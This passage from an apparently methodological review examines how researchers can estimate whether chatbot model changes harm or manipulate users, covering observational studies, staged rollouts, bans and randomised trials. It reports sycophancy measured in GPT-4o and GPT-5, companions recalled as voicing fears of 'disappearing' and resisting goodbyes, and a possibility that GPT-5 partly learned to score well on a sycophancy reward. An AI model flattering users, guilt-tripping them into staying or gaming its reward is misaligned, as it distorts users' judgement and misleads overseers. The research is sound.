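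Public attention may also have changed who was posting. As outsiders became more interested in AI companions, the people Lee and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer private groups, where they felt less exposed to harassment. If contented members left and angry ones stayed to protest, the average would fall without anyone becoming unhappier.

Posts about model changes surged immediately after the release, and Lee and colleagues argue that this makes it likely the release caused the other shifts as well. The surge shows that people noticed the new model, but not that the release was still lowering the forum's mood three months later.

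### Protest posts and the main ChatGPT forum

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical uses. The posts came from only 381 accounts. People who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had no reason to use the hashtag, so the percentages describe the protesters, not ChatGPT users in general.

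*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts, mostly on X, from the first 48 hours after the switch. Naito chose this short window because OpenAI was updating GPT-5 without documenting the changes, and a longer study would have mixed reactions to different versions. Attachment appeared in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people respond to loss, but it could also reflect who uses X in each language, or how readily they write about their feelings there. The same switch produced very different rates of public grief in the two languages, so a count of grieving posts is a poor measure of how a model affected people.

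Dai and colleagues' three-year study of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum covers a wider range of users. Between January 2023 and November 2025, posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 to 3.0 per cent of the total. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 per cent to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025.

Their trend lines could bend only on the dates of twelve releases, and they accepted a bend if it reappeared in at least 50 of 100 random resamplings of the posts. For both topics, a bend at GPT-4o's release in May 2024 met this standard.

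The resampling shows that the result doesn't depend on a handful of posts, but it can't replace a placebo test, because the model allowed changes only on release dates. If the twelve releases were evenly spaced over the period, no day would be more than about six weeks from one of them, so the model would still assign a change with some other cause to a nearby release. The researchers also averaged each series over 30 days, which blurs when a change began. To test the date properly, they could let the slope change on any day and check whether the best-fitting date is still in mid-May.

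### Character.AI reviews by app version

Munira and Manikonda matched each Google Play review of Character.AI in their dataset to the version of the app available at the time. They called a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. Ratings rose and fell repeatedly, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Phrases such as "bring back old c.ai" recurred in the reviews.

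The threshold of 0.3 stars was also roughly the average change between versions, so shocks were not rare, and chance alone could produce many of them. If each version has 50 reviews and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the difference between two versions' averages has a standard error of 0.3 stars. About a third of updates would then count as shocks even if the app never changed. Averages based on thousands of reviews would fluctuate much less, so a threshold should account for the number of reviews.

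Reviews of shock versions contained only slightly more anger and sadness than reviews of other versions. App versions also don't necessarily correspond to model versions, because a company can replace the model on its servers without updating the app, or release an app update that only moves a button or adds advertising. Munira and Manikonda acknowledge that they can't fully isolate the effect of a version from other influences. They propose matching reviews to release notes in future work, which would at least separate updates that changed the chatbot from updates that changed only other parts of the app.

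### Sycophancy in live ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 avoids many of these problems because the two models served users at the same time. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. A news story or a school holiday would have affected both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

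OpenAI also gave both models a fixed set of messages. The average sycophancy score fell by 64 per cent, from 0.145 to 0.052. The result is more credible because two different methods found falls of similar size. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an independent audit, also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in ChatGPT itself, although GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

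The live-traffic figures are relative, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. A fall of 69 per cent could mean a drop from 10 per cent of responses to 3.1, or from 0.1 per cent to 0.03, and the larger drop would matter far more to users. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as one of its rewards. If a similar score produced the live figures, part of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to score well.

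This is good evidence that behaviour changed, but not that the change affected users. Sycophancy is also only one way to manipulate people, and a model could flatter users less while making them feel guiltier about leaving.

### Attachment and manipulation

The August switch therefore coincided with a large fall in sycophancy and a gloomier mood on a companion forum. Someone who used the forum's mood to measure manipulation would conclude that the less sycophantic model was more manipulative.

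The mistake comes from treating distress after a switch as if it had one source. It has at least four:

change in measured distress = effect of the new model's replies + grief for the old model + anger at having no choice + change in who posts

Suppose the new model's replies lower users' distress by 2 points, but losing the old model raises it by 5. Measured distress rises by 3 points, so the better model looks harmful. An interrupted time series would correctly estimate the total effect of the switch, but it can't separate the effect of the new model's replies from the effect of losing the old model.

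Losing a chatbot is enough to cause grief. Lai describes research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Its users also spoke of death and departure, though they had no new model to complain about. In the #keep4o posts, users expressed anger about choice, and one called being able to pick a conversation partner "a basic right". GPT-4o's defenders may also have been wrong about what they had lost. Keeman and Keeman's replay found no significant difference in empathy scores between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, although a model can feel unfamiliar without scoring lower on empathy.

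People who sign up after a switch can't miss a model they never used, so comparing new users avoids confounding from withdrawal distress. A company could compare the first month of use among people who joined shortly before the switch with that of people who joined just after it. The earlier group should include only people who joined at least a month before the switch, so that their first month doesn't include it. Publicity around the release may attract different kinds of people, which a sign-up survey could help detect.

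Grief for a model is weak evidence that it manipulated anyone. A patient may mourn a good therapist who retires, and one of the protesters in Lai's study missed GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business. An absence of grief doesn't show that a model wasn't manipulative either, since successful manipulation can leave a user satisfied.

Some of the interviews by Lee and colleagues bear more directly on manipulation. A few of the 13 people they spoke to described companions that voiced fears of "disappearing", and one described a companion that was reluctant to end conversations. These expressions of vulnerability often strengthened the bond. Playing on guilt to keep someone talking is manipulation, whether or not the user later mourns the chatbot.

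These are recollections from people who were deeply involved with their companions, some of whom had written instructions that shaped the chatbot's personality. Transcripts would show what the models wrote and whether the users had asked for it. Researchers could also compare the models directly, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API after retiring it from ChatGPT, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. They could send the same goodbye messages to GPT-4o and its successors and count how often each model's replies urge the user to stay.

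## Staged and partial rollouts with comparison groups

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of a new model with the effects of anything else that changed on the same date. If some users keep the old model for a while, researchers can measure what changed for them over the same weeks and subtract it from the change among users who switched. This method is called difference-in-differences, and Yuan and colleagues applied it to Replika users on Reddit. It works better when a company decides who gets the new version than when users decide for themselves.

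### Four averages

Say a company gives a new version to users in one region in May and leaves a second region on the old version until autumn. In April and June it asks a random sample of users in both regions whether they have broken off contact with a friend or relative in the past month.

| | April | June | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Region with the new version | 4.0% | 5.2% | +1.2 points |
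| Region with the old version | 3.0% | 3.6% | +0.6 points |

The estimated effect is

(after − before in the first region) − (after − before in the second region) = 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison in the first region alone would give 1.2 points, and comparing the two regions in June alone would give 1.6.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) define it in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*: without the treatment (here, the new version), the average outcomes of the two groups would have followed parallel paths. The regions can start at different levels, as long as the gap between them would have stayed the same.

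Whether paths are parallel can depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If rates in both regions would have risen by a fifth without the new version, the second region's rate would go from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent and the first region's from 4.0 to 4.8. The new version would then account for only 0.4 points of the first region's rise. The choice of scale matters less when the groups start at similar levels.

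Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the first region with the old version, but they can use an event-study plot to check whether the regions followed similar trends before the release. For each month, they plot the gap between the regions minus the gap in the last month before the release. The points before the release should lie close to zero, and the points after it show whether the effect appears at once or builds up. Flat points beforehand make it more believable that the regions would have kept following similar trends without the release, but they don't prove it. Something else could still have happened in one region in May, and noisy data can hide an earlier difference in trends as large as the effect.

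### When release dates are staggered

Companies often release a new version to one group of users after another. The usual regression for such data has a separate level for each group, a separate level for each month and a single coefficient for having the new version. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, shows that this coefficient is a weighted average of all the comparisons between two groups over two periods. In some of these, the comparison group already has the new version. If the effect on that group is still growing, the regression subtracts the growth as if it were an ordinary trend.

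This can hide an effect completely. Suppose a new version adds 1 point to users' distress in their first month with it and 3 points in their second. An early group gets it in month 2 and a late group in month 3. Nothing else affects distress, so the table shows only what the version adds.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early group | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late group | 0 | 0 | 1 |

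From month 1 to month 2, the early group's distress rises by 1 point and the late group's doesn't change, which correctly gives an effect of 1. From month 2 to month 3, the late group's distress rises by 1 and the early group's by 2, which gives an effect of −1. If the groups are equal in size, the regression weights these two comparisons equally, so its estimate is zero. The true average effect across the months in which people had the version is about 1.7 points.

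The problem matters for manipulation because emotional dependence would probably deepen with exposure. It also occurs in real data, as Goodman-Bacon found when reanalysing research on laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. In the usual regression, these laws appeared to prevent about 3 suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5.

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group in each period:

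ATT(g, t) = average of Y(t, g) − Y(t, never) among people who first got the version in period g.

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. Y(t, g) is a person's outcome in period t if she first gets the version in period g, and Y(t, never) is her outcome in that period if she never gets it. The comparison group includes only people who never get the version or don't have it yet. Researchers can average the effects by length of exposure to see whether harm grows with exposure.

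In the example, this method gives the correct effect of 1 point for month 2 and no estimate for month 3, because by then everyone has the new version. A company that wants to measure effects after six months therefore has to leave some users on the old version for six months. The method also assumes that people keep the new version once they have it, so it doesn't suit a product that lets them switch back.

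### Who decides who gets the new version

Parallel trends are more believable for some rollouts than for others.

| How users get the new version | Natural comparison group | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery sets each user's release date | Users with later dates | The comparison ends once everyone has the version |
| By region | Regions still on the old version | News, laws and school holidays differ between regions |
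| By subscription plan | Users on other plans | Some people upgrade to get the new version |
| By age | People just on the other side of the age limit | Other things change at the same age |
| By choice | Users who didn't choose it | People choose for reasons related to the outcome |

A lottery is the best way to decide who waits in a staged rollout because the order then depends only on chance. It also makes the usual difference-in-differences regression easier to interpret. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) shows that when rollout dates are random, this regression estimates a weighted average of the effects of getting the treatment earlier or later, though a company may want to know a different average.

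Opt-in early access and menus that let people pick a model bring back self-selection. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between people who choose a version and those who don't. Like matching, though, it can't account for whatever prompted the choice at that moment, such as a breakup. An event-study plot wouldn't reveal the problem if the breakups happened in the same month as the switch.

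A company that wants to offer early access can still learn something by inviting users at random. It should then compare everyone it invited with everyone it didn't, whichever version they ended up using.

### Invitations as an instrument

Suppose a company invites some of its users to try a new version. Of those invited, 60 per cent use it, as do 10 per cent of the others, who find it in a menu. A month later, the invited group scores 0.5 points higher than the others on a scale of emotional dependence. This difference is the effect of the invitation. The effect on people who used the new version because they were invited must be larger, since the invitation did not change which version the other half of users used.

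An instrumental variable is something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. If the invitation qualifies,

effect on people moved by the invitation = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use = 0.5 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.0 point.

Of every 100 users, 10 would use the new version without an invitation, 40 wouldn't use it even with one, and the other 50 would use it only if invited. If the invitation affects only those 50 users' scores, those scores have to rise by an average of 1 point to raise the average for all 100 by 0.5.

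The exclusion assumption is that the invitation affects dependence only by getting people to use the new version. An email promising an assistant that "really understands you" could violate this by changing how people feel about the assistant they already have. If the email alone added 0.1 points to everyone's score, the true effect would be 0.8 points, not the estimated 1.0. The error is larger when the invitation has less influence on use. If it raised use by only 5 percentage points, the same 0.1 would inflate the estimate by 2 points.

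The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't discourage anyone from using the new version. The result applies only to the 50 people in 100 who used the new version because they were invited. The 10 who sought it out themselves may include those most prone to attachment, and the experiment can't show how the new version affected them.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

The closest precedent for a staged rollout with a mental health outcome is Facebook's expansion across colleges. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at other colleges in turn, and to the general public in September 2006. Students needed a college email address to join, so they couldn't sign up before Facebook reached their college, however lonely they were. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the opening dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a student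 health survey from 2000 to 2008.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations. This corresponds to an estimated increase of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25 per cent, and to an estimated 22 per cent or so of the effect of losing a job.

Facebook reached more selective colleges first, and students at the early colleges already had worse mental health. But Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the groups of colleges were diverging before Facebook arrived, and the estimate fell only to 0.077 when they allowed each group its own linear trend. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, whose length of access to Facebook differed because they started college in different years. This comparison doesn't require parallel trends between colleges, and it too suggested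 that the harm grew with exposure.

Their event-study plot shows the problem with staggered dates. The usual regression estimates a roughly flat effect after Facebook's arrival, but four newer methods, including that of Callaway and Sant'Anna, estimate an effect that grows. The newer methods could follow the effect for only about two semesters, because after that no colleges without Facebook remained for comparison.

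The study estimates the effect of using Facebook, and its evidence on causes points to students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers, not to manipulation by the company. The design would also be hard to repeat with a whole AI assistant, because people waiting for one company's assistant can use another's, whereas Facebook had few close substitutes at the time. A staged release of a single feature, such as memory, would be more practical if rivals didn't already offer it.

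### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Researchers can also learn from the sudden removal of an assistant. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned four weeks later. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, point out that people's gradual adoption of a language model may depend on their skill, motivation or current project. The ban affected all Italian users at once, regardless of these factors.

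Bonabi and colleagues studied the output of programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) did the same in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, but reached the opposite conclusion about less experienced programmers.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
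| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Main measure | Whether someone produced anything that day | Number of contributions per week |
| Less experienced users | About 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days | 15.2% less output during the ban |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture the effects on software development. Yet they report similar overall results when they limit their own analysis to the first week of the ban, so the length of the period probably isn't the whole explanation. The choice of countries and measures may also matter.

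Bonabi and colleagues estimate that Italy's ban reduced output by 6.4 per cent across programmers of all levels. Their event study passes the usual test, since no earlier week differs significantly from the last week before the ban. But relative to the comparison countries, Italian output was about 6 per cent higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in that last week, and most of this difference had disappeared by the fourth week before the ban. A simple average of the weekly estimates gives a fall of 6.4 per cent if the baseline is all eight weeks before the ban, but about 4 per cent if it is only the last four.

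Many Italians may also have kept using ChatGPT during the ban. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found signs that people got around the ban with Tor, software that hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues note that such workarounds would make the estimated effects too small. The ban could serve as an instrument, like the invitation, but researchers can't tell from the GitHub data who stopped using ChatGPT, so they can't divide the change in output by the change in use.

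In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian financial analysts with a closer group, foreign analysts who covered the same firms. The Italians issued relatively fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. The researchers also used software that detects AI-written text to confirm that the Italians were using AI less.

All three studies concern work, not well-being or manipulation. Weekly surveys of loneliness in Italy and France that spring could have extended the design to well-being, but if loneliness had risen in Italy, the reason might only have been that people missed ChatGPT, as many users missed GPT-4o after its removal.

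### Age limits

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that the change would take effect by 25 November and that, until then, a daily limit would start at two hours and gradually shrink.

An age limit makes a regression discontinuity design possible. Someone a month short of 18 is much like someone a month past it, except that only the older one can chat. Researchers therefore estimate

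effect of access at 18 = average outcome just above 18 − average outcome just below 18,

usually by fitting a separate line on each side of the birthday to allow for gradual changes with age.

The comparison fails if something else changes abruptly at 18. For example, teenagers may move to adult health services or gain access to other adult websites. Researchers could measure the jump at 18 in a year before the limit took effect and subtract it from the jump afterwards.

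Age checks also make mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about how the company would verify ages. If some 17-year-olds still get in and some adults can't, researchers can treat the age limit as an instrument and divide the jump in the outcome at 18 by the jump in use.

It would be harder to separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of losing one. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that the ban itself could put young people at risk of self-harm. If 17-year-olds turned out to be more distressed than 18-year-olds, the cause could be losing the chatbot, so the difference wouldn't show that using it had been good for them. The design also provides little evidence about long-term use, because by mid-2026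 someone who had just turned 18 had spent months without official access, and the comparison would capture only a few weeks of renewed use.

No published study seems to have used Character.AI's limit in this way. Researchers have applied the design to Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, with adolescents' frequency and duration of social media use as the main outcomes. It makes sense to measure use first, because researchers can't learn the effects of use from an age limit that doesn't change it.

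### Users who influence each other

These designs can misestimate a new version's effect when it also affects people who don't have it. Suppose the new version raises its users' distress by 1.0 point, and those users then quarrel with friends who still have the old version, raising the friends' distress by 0.4 points. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of 0.6 points instead of 1.0.

Releasing the version to whole communities at once reduces this problem. Braghieri and colleagues' estimate for Facebook, 0.085 standard deviations, covers everyone at a college, including the roughly 15 per cent of students without an account. Dividing it by 0.85 gives an effect of 0.1 standard deviations per member if Facebook had no effect on non-members, which is the exclusion assumption again. The researchers doubt that non-members account for most of the effect, since each non-member would have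 to be worse off by an implausible 0.57 standard deviations.

However, people in the same community tend to resemble each other, so each additional person provides less information. With m users in each town and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, a study needs

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many users as it would if the company assigned them individually. With 1,000 users per town and a correlation of only 0.01, this is about 11 times as many.

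### Rare harms

Even without this problem, detecting a rare harm takes a very large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in a rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a simple randomised comparison needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

users in each group. If 1 in 10,000 users normally comes to serious harm in a month and the new version doubles that risk, each group needs about 235,000 users. If only half of the people offered the version use it and the risk doubles only for them, each group needs about 784,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage this, but an outside researcher with a survey of 5,000 couldn't.

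Braghieri and colleagues used about 360,000 survey responses for their main estimate, but found no statistically significant effect on depression diagnoses, therapy or antidepressant use among students overall. They did find significant increases in these outcomes among the students they predicted to be most susceptible to mental illness, based on fixed characteristics such as gender. Researchers studying AI assistants could also focus on susceptible users, provided they identify them from information recorded before the rollout.

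### What a company would have to record and release

To run these designs, outsiders would need a company to keep and share:

- the rule that determined who got the new version and when, including any lottery
- the date it offered each user the version and, separately, the date that person first used it
- which model, system prompt and memory settings each user had
- each user's region, plan and age before the release
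- records for everyone in the rollout, including people who later left
- the dates of other changes to the product

They would also need outcomes from before the release. A survey that starts on release day can't show whether the groups were already diverging.

Some of this can be done without exposing anyone's identity, as in the Facebook study. Facebook's front page used to list the colleges it had recently reached, so Braghieri and colleagues worked out most of the opening dates from archived copies of the page. The association that ran the health survey then matched the dates to its data and removed anything that could identify a college before sharing the results.

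For a rollout by region, a company might only have to publish accurate dates, which researchers could match by region to respondents in an existing health survey. A lottery among individual users is harder to study from outside because the assignments aren't public. With users' consent, an independent organisation could link the company's list of who received each version to their survey answers and remove their names. Researchers could then study the effects on users without seeing any conversations, though they would need conversations or access to both versions to find out what the new one did differently.

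## Randomised trials as a check on observational estimates

Companies rarely let outsiders randomise a release, but researchers can recruit and randomise their own participants. A trial can estimate an effect of use by randomising who can use an assistant, or an effect of the assistant's behaviour by randomising how it replies. Data on anything participants choose for themselves during the trial, such as how long to chat, remain observational.

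### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 for one day. All had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

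Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028). This group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations). Emotional state, broader well-being and working hours didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Uneven dropout makes these results less certain. In the 14-day group, 263 people (85.9 per cent) completed the final survey, compared with 237 (74.3 per cent) in the one-day group. Money may be part of the reason, since people could earn $80 for giving up AI for 14 days but $5.71 for one day.

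Lee bounds would trim about 13.6 per cent of those who completed the survey in the 14-day group, or 36 people. If individual changes in loneliness follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, trimming the 36 people with either the largest or the smallest changes would move the group's average by about 0.15. The effect could therefore lie anywhere from −0.25 to +0.05, a worst-case range that includes zero. Zhao and colleagues instead used methods that assume their recorded data account for who dropped out.

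The researchers also departed from their preregistered analysis, which would have compared the groups at the final survey, adjusting for initial scores. Their main estimate instead combines all the surveys taken during the trial and adjusts for demographic characteristics. A version of the planned comparison, weighted for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. This is reassuring, but with a p-value of 0.028, a less precise analysis might not have found a statistically significant effect. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better for it.

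Even if the effect is real, it isn't evidence of manipulation. Some people in the 14-day group described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked an AI. An assistant could replace such conversations even if every reply were honest and useful.

### A chatbot friend for students

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial of 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a bot designed to be a caring friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

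Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did, but it had no greater effect on loneliness. The chatbot looks worse than a human texting partner for reducing loneliness, but someone who uses a chatbot late at night may have nobody to text.

With about 99 students per group, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, or about 0.24 if loneliness before and after the trial correlated at 0.8. It would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.10 found in the deactivation trial. The researchers caution that their results don't show that chatbots are harmful, and they say more isolated people might benefit from them.

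### Time spent in the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports both experimental and observational findings from a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 participants. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned each participant to use a text or voice version and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

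None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

This second result is observational because the researchers didn't assign each person a set number of minutes. They asked for at least five minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28 (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, first version). They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the trial, such as a breakup, that could increase both chatting and loneliness. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang says the researchers are wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily bad.

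The randomised part of the trial offers a rough check. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those using text. If extra time made people lonelier, the engaging-voice group should have ended up lonelier, unless the voice had a benefit that offset this. The trial found no such difference, but an extra two minutes a day may be too little to matter. A direct test would randomly assign some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

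The first version of the paper also shows how adjusting for time can mislead. It reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting, but the voice itself affected how long people chatted.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to chat by text or with an engaging voice. Half the people in each group are lonely, and neither mode changes that. With text, lonely people chat for six minutes and the others for three. With voice, everyone chats for six. Among people who chat for six minutes, all the text users are lonely but only half the voice users are, so voice seems to halve loneliness although it has no effect. Time spent is a collider because both the assigned mode and the user's loneliness influence it.

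The other trials also report observational findings. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer. They suggest that AI may have become a bigger part of these people's routines. But early adopters may also differ in age, work or friendships, any of which could explain why they benefited more.

### Warmer and more flattering models

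Researchers can study the effect of a chatbot's behaviour by giving everyone a chatbot and randomising how it responds. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the high end, the model simulated emotions, claimed lived experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the low end it was cold and formal. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

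The relationship-seeking versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and increased their wish for future AI companionship by a similar amount. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, not the warmest.

Warmth had no detectable effect on mental health. The estimated difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, which included loneliness, the interval was −0.02 to 0.10. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that warmth causes substantial average harm within a month.

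Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After a single conversation, those who received endorsement considered themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends, on seven-point scales. They also rated the replies more highly and were more likely to want to use the model again.

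This experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, because the comparison model disapproved of people's actions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral model. Over three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no chatbot.

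People assigned to the flattering version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and their emotional well-being didn't differ significantly. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so flattery may have less effect in ordinary use.

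Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments that come closer to measuring manipulation than the trials of use do. Participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They preferred flattering replies, which impaired their judgement by making them more confident that they were right. However, the experiments mostly measured attitudes and intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised to the people they had quarrelled with.

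### Where the trials and the observational studies agree

The trials support some observational findings better than others.

| Observational finding | Closest trial result | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Daily AI users are more often depressed | Two weeks without AI had no significant effect on emotional state | The trial doesn't support a causal effect, but depression may change slowly |
| People who increase their chatbot use are more isolated months later | Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness | Same direction, but different kinds of use |
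| People who seek companionship from chatbots have lower well-being | A warmer chatbot increased attachment but didn't measurably affect health | Different questions |
| Users give more thumbs up to conversations flagged as disempowering | People preferred flattering replies | Same direction |

A survey estimate and a trial estimate can be similar in size without confirming each other. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the odds ratio of 1.29 for depression corresponds to roughly 0.14 standard deviations, which is close to the 0.10 in the deactivation trial. But the survey compared depression in daily users with depression in everyone else, including people who never used AI, while the trial measured how regular users' loneliness changed when they stopped.

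The deactivation trial also bears on whether heavy use causes loneliness. If it does, the heaviest users should benefit most from stopping. But Zhao and colleagues found that daily time on AI made almost no difference to the effect of stopping (coefficient 0.002). This fits the view that lonely people choose to use AI more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people estimated their own time and the trial excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

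The trial by Zhao and colleagues gives more support to the idea that AI displaces human company than the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues. The heavier Character.AI users in the year-long study might have lost human company for other reasons. In the trial, randomly chosen participants lost access to AI, and their contact with other people rose. However, the trial's participants mostly used a general assistant for practical tasks, so companion apps could have a different effect.

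Kirk and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the link between companionship and low well-being, but everyone in their trial talked to a chatbot. If talking to any chatbot made people equally unhappy, comparing the warm and cold groups would not reveal the effect. Their participants also hadn't chosen the chatbot's style, whereas people who seek out a companion app may be more susceptible to it.

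The evidence on preferences is easier to reconcile. The high approval rates that Sharma and colleagues found could have reflected which users leave ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to try flattering, neutral and challenging models without labels, then choose one to continue with. Everyone had to choose, and 54.6 per cent picked the flattering model. Many people therefore prefer flattery, at least after a short conversation, but this doesn't show that they prefer every kind of disempowering reply.

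### Short trials, paid volunteers and hidden harm

None of these trials exposed people to an assigned condition for more than four weeks, and effects can change over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at ending conversations grew over the month. A one-day trial would have overstated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking versions and understated the attachment they created.

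The volunteers may also differ from the users who matter most. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who depends on a chatbot every night might refuse at that price, so the trial probably excluded some of the most attached users. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but not representative of all users.

The average effect can also be small when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose a chatbot worsens the mental health of 2 per cent of its users by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect is 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 39,000 people in each group, or about 14,000 if scores before and after the trial correlated at 0.8.

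Kirk and colleagues looked for such a minority by tracking how each person's feelings changed. They found that 23.0 per cent of participants liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder when conversations ended, a pattern they consider an early sign of dependency. That figure alone is weak evidence of dependency, because a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if both trends were random and equally likely to rise or fall.

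The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate was one for every 11 when they compared people who used the relationship-seeking version and discussed emotional topics with people who used the relationship-avoiding version and discussed politics. The pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis, but the result shows that a trial can find no average effect on mental health and still detect a warning sign in some participants.

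Trials often test whether vulnerable people respond differently, but these tests have low statistical power. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that flattery had more effect on people with weaker social ties. This is evidence against a large difference, but it doesn't rule out a severe effect on a small group.

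Ethics limits what researchers can test. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they chose relatively minor conflicts to minimise distress. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. No responsible researcher would assign a suicidal person to a chatbot that encouraged suicide, so trials can't directly measure the worst harms.

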